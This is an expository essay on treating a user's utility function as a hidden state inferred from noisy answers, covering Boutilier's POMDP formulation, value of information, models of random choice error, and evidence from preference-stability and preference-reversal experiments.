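# Modelling a user's utility as a hidden state revealed only through answers: the conceptual difficulties

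## Utility as a hidden state: the model and its assumptions

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants in enough detail to choose on their behalf. Doctors do it when they help a patient decide between treatments, and programmers need a method for it when they build software that books flights or runs errands for its users. Decision theorists describe what a person wants with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome. Nobody can look this function up, so a system has to infer it from the user's answers to questions, and each question takes the user time and effort.

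*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gave this situation its standard mathematical form. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a general model of acting over time when the state of the world is hidden. In Boutilier's version, the hidden state is the user's utility function, which is fixed. The user's answers are noisy evidence about it, and the system must decide which questions to ask and when to stop asking and act. Researchers who build AI assistants were still using this version in 2026, with few changes. It requires people to have utility functions of this kind, but the mathematics does not settle whether they do.

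### Utility and expected utility

Suppose that a system must pick one decision from a list, and that it knows how probable each outcome is under each decision. It does not know how much the user would like the outcomes. Write u(s) for the utility of outcome s. The expected utility of a decision d is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(d, u) = Σₛ Pr(s | d) · u(s)

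The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the choice of whether to take an umbrella as its example. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.3, and a walker assigns a utility of 1 to staying dry without an umbrella to carry, 0.8 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting soaked. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Taking it gives 0.8 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. If carrying it were enough of a nuisance to lower the 0.8 to 0.6, the three outcomes would still rank in the same order, but the walker should leave the umbrella at home. The utilities therefore have to represent how strongly the walker prefers one outcome to another, as well as the order of the outcomes.

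The standard gamble, which goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, measures that strength by the risks a person will accept. The interviewer sets the utility of the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, then asks whether the person would rather have an outcome in between for certain, or a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The lottery's expected utility is l × 1 + (1 − l) × 0 = l. If the theory is right about people, someone who takes the certain outcome has shown that its utility is at least l.

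*Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a clinical example. The questioner asks a patient to imagine a health condition that limits everyday activities, then asks whether they would take a pill that cures the condition with some probability and otherwise causes a painless death. In a conventional interview, the questioner varies the probability until the patient's answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome. A patient whose answer changes at 0.9 has given life with the condition a utility of 0.9.

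### Hidden states and beliefs

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces POMDPs with a robot that is lost in an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots or fails to move, and its sensors sometimes report a corridor as a corner. A POMDP for this robot lists the possible states (here, locations), the available actions, the rewards and two sets of probabilities. The transition model gives the chance of ending up in each location after each action, and the observation model gives the chance of each sensor reading in each location.

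Since the robot never sees its location directly, it keeps a probability for every location. These probabilities form its belief state, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Under this rule, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the chance of that observation if the hypothesis were true. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor of four squares in which the third is the goal and the other three look alike. The robot starts with a probability of one third for each of those three. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise takes it west, and it does not see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it tries to move east again without seeing the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, because a robot that had started in either of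 the western squares would probably have seen the goal by now.

The robot's beliefs change partly because it learns and partly because it moves. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, since in general every action does both. For example, stopping to ask the way also delays the robot, and driving into a dead end also teaches it something. Boutilier's model of a user is the special case in which questions only gather information.

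### Boutilier's formulation

| Part of the POMDP | Lost robot | Preference elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Its location | The user's utility function u |
| Actions | Movements | Questions, and final decisions that end the process |
| Transition model | Chance that a movement succeeds | u never changes |
| Observations | Sensor readings | The user's answers |
| Observation model | Chance of each reading in each location | Chance of each answer, given the question and u (the response model) |
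| Rewards | A payoff at the goal | A cost for each question, then the expected utility of the decision under u |

With n outcomes, u is a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the belief state P is a probability density over all such lists. Each question q has a cost c(q), which can include the mental burden on the user and the time the exchange takes. Boutilier keeps the cost of a question constant for simplicity, but grants that it could reasonably depend on u.

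The response model for a standard gamble about outcome i at probability l consists of two error rates. The false-positive rate is the chance that the user says "yes, I prefer the certain outcome" when uᵢ is below l. The false-negative rate is the chance that the user says "no" when uᵢ is at least l. Both rates stay the same however far uᵢ is from l, a simplification that richer models of error drop.

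When an answer r arrives, Bayes' rule turns the old belief P into a new one:

P_r(u) = Pr(r | q, u) · P(u) / ∫ Pr(r | q, v) · P(v) dv

After each answer, the model multiplies the weight of every candidate utility function by the chance that a user with that function would have given that answer. It then divides each weight by the total so that the weights add up to one again.

If the system stops asking, its best course is the decision with the highest expected utility, averaged over the candidates it still considers possible. Expected utility is linear in u, so the system needs only the average utility of each outcome. However, multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten leaves that person's choices unchanged but gives that candidate ten times the influence on the average. Boutilier (2003) later pointed out that decisions reached this way are sensitive to the precise representation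 of the utility function. Putting every candidate on the same scale from 0 to 1 makes the sum well defined, but it also treats the distance from the worst outcome to the best as equally large under every candidate, which no answer to a standard gamble could confirm.

The last piece is the Bellman equation, which defines V*(P), the value of holding belief P and acting as well as possible from there on:

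V*(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) · V*(P_r) ] }

The system takes the better of two options. It can decide now and collect the expected utility of the best decision. Or it can ask the best question, pay for it, and carry on from whatever belief the answer produces, with the possible answers weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number at or just below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. V* appears on both sides because the system faces the same choice again after each answer. (Boutilier writes the cost with a plus sign, which makes c(q) a negative number.)

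The equation is hard to solve because utilities and possible questions both vary continuously and V* has no convenient closed form. Boutilier therefore approximated V* with quadratic functions. For a problem with only four outcomes and six decisions, the main part of the computation took about 3.3 hours on a PC of the time. Choosing a question afterwards took hundredths of a second, but the approximation was loose enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Faster machines and better approximations can ease these problems, but they don't affect whether the equation describes the user correctly.

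### What one question is worth

In a simple example, a system can give the user either a safe alternative with a known utility of 0.6 or an outcome with an unknown utility u. The system's belief about u is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average of u is 0.5. Without asking anything, the system would therefore choose the safe alternative and score 0.6.

Now let it ask one standard gamble, at l = 0.5, with a 3% chance of a wrong answer in either direction. The two answers are equally likely. Before the question, the belief has a density of 1 everywhere. After a "yes" the density is 0.97/0.5 = 1.94 above the midpoint and 0.03/0.5 = 0.06 below it. The upper half of the range has an average of 0.75 and the lower half an average of 0.25, so the expected utility of the uncertain outcome is now

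0.97 × 0.75 + 0.03 × 0.25 = 0.735

After a "yes", the expected utility is 0.735, which beats the safe alternative's 0.6, so the system switches. After a "no", it is only 0.265, so the system stays with the safe alternative. Each answer comes half the time, so the system averages 0.6675 if it asks. This is 0.0675 more than it would get without asking, so the question is worth asking if asking lowers utility by less than that.

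Decision theorists call this gain the expected value of information. It is the expected value of the best decision after the answer, minus the value of the best decision now. The gain comes entirely from cases where the answer changes what the system does. If the safe alternative were worth 0.8, the same question would be worth nothing, because even a "yes" would leave the uncertain outcome at 0.735.

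Chajewska, Koller and Parr built a system on this quantity two years before Boutilier's paper. They treated a patient's utilities as random variables with a known distribution, which a clinic could estimate from earlier patients. At each step their program found the question with the highest value of information, asked it and updated the distribution. It stopped once the expected loss from acting on incomplete knowledge fell below a threshold. They also proved that the best point to ask about for any outcome is always one where two strategies are equally good. In the small case above that point is 0.6, where the uncertain outcome would match the safe one. With the same 3% error, a question there is worth 0.0722, which is a little more than the one at 0.5 and most of the 0.08 that knowing u perfectly would be worth.

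Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on decisions about prenatal testing, using the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. The model contained 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, the program needed on average between 2.3 and 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss of utility was between 0.01 and 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it needed between 5.9 and 9 questions, and the loss was 0.015 or less. Both thresholds required far fewer questions than an interview that pins down every outcome. However, the loss was measured against each woman's recorded utility function, which itself came from elicitation interviews. The test therefore shows that a few questions can replace many, but not that the original interviews had correctly identified what the women wanted.

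### Planning several questions ahead

A program that evaluates each question separately can fail badly when questions are useful only in combination. Boutilier's example has seven outcomes and seven decisions. One decision always produces outcome 7, whose utility is between 0.7 and 0.8. Each of the other six gives equal chances of two neighbouring outcomes from the first six, with 6 and 1 counting as neighbours. The system starts with the information that exactly one neighbouring pair has utilities between 0.9 and 1 and that the remaining four outcomes have utilities between 0 and 0.1, but not which pair it is.

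The coin toss on the right pair is worth 0.95 on average. A toss that shares one outcome with the right pair is worth 0.5, and any other toss is worth 0.05. With six equally likely pairs, each toss has an expected value of 0.35, compared with 0.75 for the safe decision.

Suppose the system asks whether outcome 6 is worth at least 0.9 to the user, and assume for now that the user never errs. A "yes" leaves two candidate pairs, (5, 6) and (6, 1). A toss on either pair is then worth the average of 0.95 and 0.5, or 0.725, which is less than the 0.75 from the safe decision. A "no" leaves four candidates, and the best toss is then worth 0.5. The safe decision remains best after either answer, so the question has no value by the one-step calculation. The same holds for every other single question, so a one-step planner asks nothing and recommends outcome 7.

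If the user rates outcome 6 highly and then, in answer to a second question, rates outcome 5 highly too, only one pair remains and the toss on it is worth 0.95. In Boutilier's set-up, each answer has a 3% chance of being wrong and each question carries a penalty of 0.02. The toss is still worth about 0.92 after two such answers. His published solution includes this path and another in which the user rates outcomes 6, 4 and 3 low, which leaves only the pair 1 and 2. If answers are always correct, a plan of this kind takes two or three questions, for an average total penalty of about 0.05, and gains 0.20.

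It is hard to say how often real problems look like this, and most later work uses the one-step calculation anyway. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) acknowledges that a POMDP could give an optimal strategy, but adopts the one-step value of information as the simpler and more common approach. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) do much the same for assistants built on large language models in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They begin with an assistance game, in which user and assistant share a goal that only the user knows. Once they fix a model of how the user talks, the game becomes a POMDP. They judge it intractable to solve exactly, so their assistant looks one exchange ahead and asks only when it expects asking to be better than acting, even after a penalty for asking. Despite Boutilier's example,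 looking one step ahead can evidently work well. On a benchmark of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake, the same calculation often favoured acting at once.

An assistant that serves the same person for months can be short-sighted in another way, by valuing a question only for the current task. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, consider a preference where asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer adds 0.05 to each task that uses it. No single task justifies the question, so such an assistant never asks it, even though four uses would outweigh the penalty. Over 20 tasks in their simulated benchmark, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth acquiring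 were of this kind. An assistant that considered only the current task acquired 5.1% of them, while one that counted future tasks acquired 80.3%. Boutilier's equation can also account for future tasks, provided the reward covers all the decisions that an answer will inform.

### Four assumptions

These refinements all keep the same basic model. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Boutilier and uses it too: the user's preference profile is the hidden state, questions are actions and answers are observations. The paper adds a model of how preferences correlate across a population, so that an answer about one preference also gives the assistant information about others. With at most five questions per task, the system's responses reached 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, against 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement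 learning. Such results depend on four assumptions about the user.

The most basic assumption is that u exists before the first question. Using Bayes' rule to assign probabilities to candidate utility functions assumes that one of them is the user's and produced the answers. Some papers state this explicitly. Wei, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, list as their first assumption that a unique true utility function exists, and add that the answers contain no error. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) also assumes a "latent, true weight vector" behind each person's judgements, but allows the answers a margin of error around it. In tests on simulated users, the assumption is true by construction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prompt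 a language model to play the user and tell it what the user intends, while Wang and colleagues give each simulated user a hidden profile. A high score in these tests shows that the inference method can recover a preference the experimenters supplied, but it is not evidence that a person facing an unfamiliar choice already has one.

Fixity means that questions do not change u, so in the transition model u at each step equals u at the step before. This makes the calculation much simpler. The belief after a series of answers is the starting belief multiplied by one factor per answer, so the order of the questions does not affect the result. A patient who hears about the risk of miscarriage before the risk of Down's syndrome should end up, apart from random error, with the same estimated utilities as one who hears about them in the reverse order. If a question can change how the patient sees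 the matter, the factors no longer all refer to the same u.

A known response model is the assumption that each answer depends only on the question and u, and that the system knows how. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a belief state represents the true probabilities because the system computes it from correct models of observation and transition. In the small case above, suppose the system assumes a 3% error rate but the real rate is 40%. After a "yes" it computes 0.735 and drops the safe alternative. The correct figure is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, so the system should have kept the safe alternative, and that one answer would not reveal the mistake. The errors may not be random, either. Chajewska, Koller and Parr observed that different techniques for eliciting utilities give very different results for the same person.

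Finally, authority concerns the reward. The model scores the final decision by the same u that produced the answers. This is easy to overlook because the notation has only one u, but the two roles can be separated. Boutilier mentions a variation in which the system maximises its own utility, such as a seller's profit, and uses the user's utility only to predict what the user will buy. The inference about u could then be the same as before, but the decision would be judged by a quite different standard. A system intended to serve the user also needs a justification for its standard. Even if it has correctly identified the u behind someone's answers, there can be reason to doubt that u should determine the decision, for instance because the person misunderstood what one of the outcomes would be like.

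Boutilier left several "interesting challenges" for later, including utility functions that change over time, and learning the response model and the dynamics instead of stipulating them. Chajewska, Koller and Parr had also proposed assigning probabilities to future changes in a user's preferences, an application they called "more philosophically controversial". These extensions relax the assumptions of fixity and a known response model. They keep the assumptions of existence and authority, because a utility function that changes every day still has to exist on each day, and somebody still has to choose which day's version the decision should serve.

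## Random error in answers

Boutilier's response model uses the same error rates for easy and hard questions. Other models make the chance of a wrong answer depend on how close the options are. A system can reach different conclusions from the same answers under different models. Most of these models describe noise, which is error that varies at random from one answer to the next while the utility behind the answers stays fixed. Wording and format can also push answers in a consistent direction. Asking again in the same way does not average out this error, so it isn't noise in this sense.

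### Five models of a noisy choice

When a person chooses between options A and B, d is the difference u(A) − u(B). In a standard gamble, A is the certain outcome and B is the lottery, so d is u(A) − l.

| Model | Chance of choosing A | Where the variation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error | 1 − ε if d is positive, ε if d is negative | Occasional slips |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)) | Random error in judging each option |
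| Normal | Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve | The same, with bell-shaped errors |
| Threshold | 1 if d is above δ, 0 if d is below −δ, ½ in between | Differences too small to notice |
| Random preference | The share of the person's utility functions that rank A above B | A new utility function for each answer |

Under a constant error rate, people always know which option they prefer but occasionally slip, for example by pressing the wrong button. Economists call these slips trembles. Wilcox's *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context* describes a version in which someone who trembles picks at random and is right half the time, so trembling on 6% of questions produces an error rate of 3%. Under this model, a person is as likely to get a life-or-death choice wrong as a choice between two nearly identical hotel rooms.

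In the logistic model, mistakes become rarer as the difference in utility, d, grows, and the sharpness β sets how quickly. With β = 10 and utilities between 0 and 1, a person picks the better option 73% of the time when d is 0.1, 95% when it is 0.3 and 99.3% when it is 0.5. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, and other fields call it the Boltzmann or Luce-Shepard rule. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) list a dozen papers that assume it when training AI systems from human comparisons.

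The normal model, also called probit, goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1927. As Benavoli and Azzimonti explain in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2026), it differs from the logistic model only in the distribution of the errors. In both, a person perceives each option's utility with some random error and picks whichever seems higher at that moment. The models make similar predictions for close choices but differ more on easy ones. If both give the better option a 73% chance when the difference in utility, d, is 0.1, then at d = 0.5 the logistic model implies a mistake about once in 150 choices and the normal model about once in 1,000. A single mistake on an easy choice therefore has much more influence on a system that uses the normal model.

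The threshold model assumes that a person cannot perceive differences in utility smaller than δ. The person always judges larger differences correctly, but guesses or says the options feel equal when the difference is smaller. With δ = 0.1 and three options worth 0.50, 0.57 and 0.64, each neighbouring pair feels equal, but the person can tell that 0.64 is better than 0.50. A system that took "they feel equal" to mean equal utility would wrongly conclude that all three were equally good.

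In the random preference model, the utility function itself varies. Wilcox compares it to an urn full of utility functions. For each question the person draws one, answers exactly according to it, and puts it back. This stretches the definition of noise, because there is no single u for the answers to depart from. A POMDP can still describe such a person if the hidden state is the fixed contents of the urn, but the reward then needs a rule for combining those utility functions, and the answers do not provide one. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, call this preference noise, and their simulations suggest that it is harder for elicitation programs to handle than errors that arise after the person has worked out the utilities.

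Choices where one option is plainly better provide some evidence on which model is right. Loomes, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2010), in *Modelling Noise and Imprecision in Individual Decisions*, give the example of two lotteries that each offer a 50% chance of €20. If the €20 doesn't come up, one lottery pays 5 cents and the other pays nothing. Every utility function that increases with money favours the lottery with the 5 cents, so under random preference nobody should choose the other one. If people instead judge each lottery with its own random error, the difference in value is so small that they should choose each lottery about half the time.

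Loomes and colleagues report a 1998 experiment in which 92 people chose from each of 45 pairs of lotteries twice. In the 40 pairs where neither lottery was plainly better, people changed their answer 18.4% of the time. In the other five pairs, they picked the worse lottery in only 13 of 920 answers. A constant error rate cannot produce both figures, and independent errors in judging each lottery do not easily explain them either. But people may spot a plainly worse lottery before they weigh anything up.

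To get round that reply, Loomes and colleagues ran an experiment with 274 people that included less obvious pairs. In one pair, the riskier lottery paid €22 with 80% probability and otherwise nothing, while the safer one paid €20 with 80% probability and otherwise €8. Participants also stated six times how much cash each lottery was worth to them. The riskier lottery's cash value was higher in 41% of comparisons, so independent errors would lead people to choose it about that often, but they chose it less than 3.5% of the time. Random preference can explain this, because any cautious utility function favours the safer lottery, even if the person's degree of caution varies from moment to moment.

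### What a cycle means

Suppose a person picks A over B, B over C, and then C over A. No utility function ranks the options that way, so a system that allowed for no error would have to reject every candidate function. Each response model can accommodate the cycle, but the explanations differ.

If a user chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and the error rate is a constant 3%, the most probable explanation is a single slip. Three of the six possible rankings (A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with the best option first) require one mistake, and the other three require two. The answers are about 32 times as probable under each ranking in the first group as under each in the second. If a system starts with all six rankings equally probable, it ends up assigning 32.3% to each of the first three and 1% to each of the others. This narrows down the ranking but doesn't identify which answer was the slip.

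In the logistic and normal models, the cycle is most probable if all three options have the same utility. Every answer is then a coin toss, and this particular cycle comes up one time in eight. The cycle is therefore evidence that the person is close to indifferent, or that their answers are very noisy. The logistic model also predicts that the reverse cycle (A over C, C over B, B over A) is exactly as common, whatever the utilities are, because the three utility differences around the cycle add up to zero. If repeated questions keep producing one direction more often than the other, the model is wrong about that person.

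Under the threshold model, a cycle can occur only if the middle option is within δ of both the best and the worst. Under random preference, a cycle can occur even when the options are not close and the person makes no mistakes. If the urn holds the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B in equal numbers, two thirds of them put A above B, two thirds put B above C, and two thirds put C above A. Three separate draws produce this cycle with probability 8/27, or about 30%. Repeating the questions does not help, because the person's majority choices form the same cycle.

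### Why independence matters more than accuracy

If the user has a fixed utility, a system may be able to reduce the noise by repeating its questions. Suppose that a user with a 3% error rate says "yes" to a standard gamble. That answer is about 32 times (0.97/0.03) as probable if the outcome's utility is above l as if it is below l, so it multiplies the odds in favour of "above" by about 32. A second "yes" with an independent 3% chance of error does the same, for a combined factor of about 1,045. A system that started from even odds would then assign "above" a probability of 99.9%.

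But perhaps the user misread the question the first time and would misread it the same way again. In that case the second "yes" adds no evidence. The factor stays at 32 and the correct probability is 97%, even after ten more repetitions.

Multiplying the factors is valid only if errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the user's utility and the questions, whether one answer is wrong has no bearing on whether another is wrong. Even slight dependence can greatly weaken the evidence. With a 3% error rate, two independent "yes" answers multiply the odds by about 1,045. If the user repeats the first answer one time in ten and otherwise considers the question afresh, the factor falls to about 248. If the user repeats it half the time, the factor is 62. Dependence can weaken the evidence more than a high error rate does. Two independent answers with a 15% error rate multiply the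 odds by 32, as much as any number of copies of a single answer with a 3% error rate, and a third independent answer raises the factor to 182.

Answers can also depend on each other because people vary them deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) asked participants to choose between the same lotteries several times. When the repetitions were far apart and unannounced, 90% of participants gave different answers to the same question at least once. When the question came up three times in a row and the instructions said so, 71% still did. Of these people, 79% said they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge. A system that assumes independent errors will treat one of the answers as a mistake, even when someone deliberately picks B because they picked A last time. Researchers have long recommended spacing repetitions out and not announcing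 them, partly for this reason.

In *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) limit how large the errors in a series of answers can be, rather than assigning them probabilities, and keep every utility function that fits the answers within that limit. One version of their method then recommends the option with the best worst-case result across those functions. This avoids assuming that the errors are independent, but somebody still has to choose the limit.

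### Weak preferences and noisy answers

Even if the answers are independent, repeating a question reveals only how often the user picks A over B. In the logistic model, that rate depends only on βd, the product of the sharpness β and the utility difference d. A rate of 73% fits a difference of 1 with a sharpness of 1, and also a difference of 0.5 with a sharpness of 2. The user may have a strong preference and answer carelessly, or a mild preference and answer carefully, and no number of repetitions of the same question will show which.

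Knox and colleagues mostly ignore the noise level because changing it has the same effect on choices as rescaling all the utilities. That is often harmless for a single user, whose best decision does not depend on the scale. The noise level does matter when a system has to weigh utilities against something else, such as the burden of another question, or when the noise varies between questions. If a patient answers more erratically about an unfamiliar treatment, a system that assumes the same noise level throughout will underestimate how strongly the patient feels about it.

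Standard gambles offer a way out, because the scale fixes the lottery's utility at l. Suppose that a user prefers the certain outcome to the lottery 73% of the time when l is 0.6. This fits a utility of 0.7 with a sharpness of 10, and it also fits a utility of 0.65 with a sharpness of 20. At l = 0.8, however, a user with a utility of 0.7 and a sharpness of 10 would choose the certain outcome 27% of the time, while one with a utility of 0.65 and a sharpness of 20 would choose it only 5% of the time. In general, if p is the rate of "yes" answers,

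ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(u − l)

This is a straight line when plotted against l. Its steepness gives β, and it crosses zero at l = u, where the user says "yes" half the time. If the user says "yes" 73% of the time at l = 0.6 and 27% of the time at l = 0.8, the left-hand side falls from 1 to −1 as l rises by 0.2, so β is 10 and u is 0.7.

The calculation assumes that sharpness is the same at both odds. If the user finds the gamble at 0.8 harder to judge, a utility of 0.65 also fits both rates, with a sharpness of 20 at l = 0.6 and 6.7 at l = 0.8. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that u lies between 0.6 and 0.8, where the majority answer changes. Asking at more values of l would show whether the line is straight, but a bend could mean either that sharpness varies or that the user does not weigh probabilities as expected utility theory requires.

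The noise formula can add further ambiguity. Apesteguia and Ballester show in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that under the standard way of adding noise to utilities, a more cautious person is not always more likely to make the cautious choice. With some common formulas for the utility of money, extreme caution makes all the utilities nearly equal, so the model predicts that the most cautious people will choose almost at random. The same rate of safe choices can then fit two very different attitudes to risk.

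Estimating any of these quantities for one person also takes many answers. Wilcox simulated people whose utilities and noise levels never changed, and had each make 100 choices between lotteries. Models fitted to those choices typically explained barely 10% of the differences between people in a new set of 50 choices. The people's true choice probabilities would have explained as much as 60 or 70%.

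### How often people contradict themselves

Wilcox took the design for the simulation from an experiment by Orme and Hey (1994), reported in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, in which people chose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, on two occasions. Loomes and colleagues cite it along with six other studies as evidence that people commonly change 15–30% of their answers when they face the same pair of gambles again. If errors are independent and occur at a constant rate ε, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2ε(1 − ε). Boutilier's 3% error rate would therefore mean that people change their answers to 5.8% of repeated questions, while the observed 15–30% implies an error rate between 8% and 18%.

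Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found a similar amount of inconsistency within a single session. They analysed 155 people's answers to 47 pairs of gambles, each shown four times. Two answers to the same pair agreed 80.7% of the time. Agreement was higher when the repetitions were closer together, which independent noise around a fixed utility would not produce. People also became more consistent with practice, but their choices came no closer to maximising expected value or expected utility. Instead, they increasingly followed simple rules of thumb, so greater consistency does not necessarily mean that the answers are a better guide to a stable utility.

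Moral choices show the same pattern. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Their larger study analysed 52 people, who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and showed them six of the comparisons twice in every session. People gave their own majority answer at least 99% of the time on the three easy comparisons, where almost everyone favoured the same patient, and 86–88% of the time on the three hard ones. Two answers to the same comparison differ more often than these figures suggest, since someone who gives their majority answer 86% of the time will contradict themselves in 24% of pairs of answers. Because some participants were much more stable than others, the average rate of contradiction on the hard comparisons was somewhat lower, at roughly one in five, which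 is similar to the rate in the studies of gambles.

Carelessness probably explains little of this. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. On the hard comparisons, people took longer on average when their answer differed from their majority answer. Answers were also less stable when a person's other choices suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. A logistic model fits these results naturally, but a constant error rate does not.

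In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people who each completed three to five sessions. Depending on the comparison, 6% to 20% of answers differed from the answer the person gave most often, and answers were less stable when the comparison involved more trade-offs. The rates may be higher among the general public, because the analysis excluded people who failed attention checks, and only about a third of those who passed completed three sessions.

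Keswani and colleagues argue that the link between difficulty and instability shows that changes in people's answers are not just random noise. The link is evidence against a constant error rate, but a logistic model with a fixed utility also implies more changes on closer choices. Their measure of difficulty may also confound noise with weak preference, because it uses weights fitted to each person's choices, and someone who answers erratically gets small weights, which make every comparison look difficult. Boerstler and colleagues put everyone's weights on a common scale and still found more instability on closer choices.

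Comparing sessions gives stronger evidence against a fixed utility. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each of a person's sessions, the models agreed slightly less the further apart in time the sessions were. Independent noise would make the models disagree by the same amount regardless of the time between sessions. The correlation between agreement and time apart was weak (−0.12), but for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, predictions based on one session generally became less accurate over time.

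## Answers that change with the way of asking

Many people choose one of two gambles but put a higher price on the other. Psychologists have studied this inconsistency since around 1970, and it is large and does not go away when the questions are repeated. A system that infers utility from answers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same person, depending on which kind of question its designers picked.

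### Description and procedure

A utility function gives each outcome one number, however anyone describes the outcome or asks about it. It can represent what people want only if their preferences meet two conditions. Description invariance means that equivalent descriptions of the options lead to the same preferences. Procedure invariance means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference order. The psychologist Slovic argues in *The Construction of Preference* that if either condition fails, maximising a utility function cannot describe what people do.

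Even the wording of a food label can make people's preferences violate description invariance. Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, cite experiments in which people's preference for ground beef depended on whether it was described as 90% lean or 10% fat. Suppose a shopper ranks the beef above chicken under one label and below it under the other. A single utility for the beef would then have to be both higher and lower than the chicken's. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, found that rewording a decision problem can also change people's preferences in risky choices.

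Slovic explains procedure invariance by comparing preferences with weights. You can find out which of two objects is heavier by putting them on opposite pans of a balance, or by weighing each one separately and comparing the readings. Both methods give the same order. Choosing between two options is like using the balance, and pricing each option is like weighing each object separately, but with preferences the two methods often give different orders.

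### The casino experiment

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, tested this on the balcony of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. Forty-four volunteers, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher, completed 53 games of one to four hours each. They played with their own money, using chips worth 5 to 25 cents. The biggest winner won $83.50 and the biggest loser lost $82.75.

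Players first chose between bets in pairs. One pair was:

| | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11/12 to win 12 chips | 1/12 to lose 24 chips | 9 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 to win 79 chips | 10/12 to lose 5 chips | 9 chips |

Later the dealer gave players each bet separately and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell it. The roulette wheel then generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the player's price, the player sold the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise the player had to play it. Naming a high price therefore could not raise the payment. Someone who valued a bet at 9 chips but asked for 20 would have to play it instead of selling it for an offer of 15.

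Players chose the two bets in this pair about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. This pattern is called a preference reversal. Over all ten pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times and then priced the long shot higher 185 of those times (81%). The opposite reversal was much less common. Players chose the long shot 255 times and priced the safer bet higher only 25 of those times.

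To test whether players asked high prices out of habit or because they liked playing the bets, Lichtenstein and Slovic included unfavourable bets that swapped the wins and losses, so that the long shot became a bet with a small chance of a large loss. In 76% of the cases where players chose that bet over its partner, they later offered to pay more to get rid of it than to get rid of the partner. A taste for playing would have lowered the amounts they offered.

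Economists had good reason to doubt the result, since it threatened their basic theory of choice. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, set out to discredit it as evidence about economic behaviour. Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen objections and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made participants behave oddly. They offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks, let people say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Other economists then raised the stakes. One put the money on the desk in front of each participant and found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

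### Why random error is not enough

If half the players truly prefer each bet, and each answer has an independent 3% chance of pointing the wrong way, then half will choose the safer bet. Of these, 97% really prefer it and will reverse only if their prices are wrong. The other 3% chose it by mistake and will reverse if their prices are right. The expected share of reversals among those who chose the safer bet is

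0.97 × 0.03 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.058

That is about 6%, compared with the 87% at the casino. A higher error rate cannot raise the share to 87%, because with an even split the share peaks at 50%, when every answer is a coin toss. Random error of this kind would also produce equal numbers of reversals in both directions.

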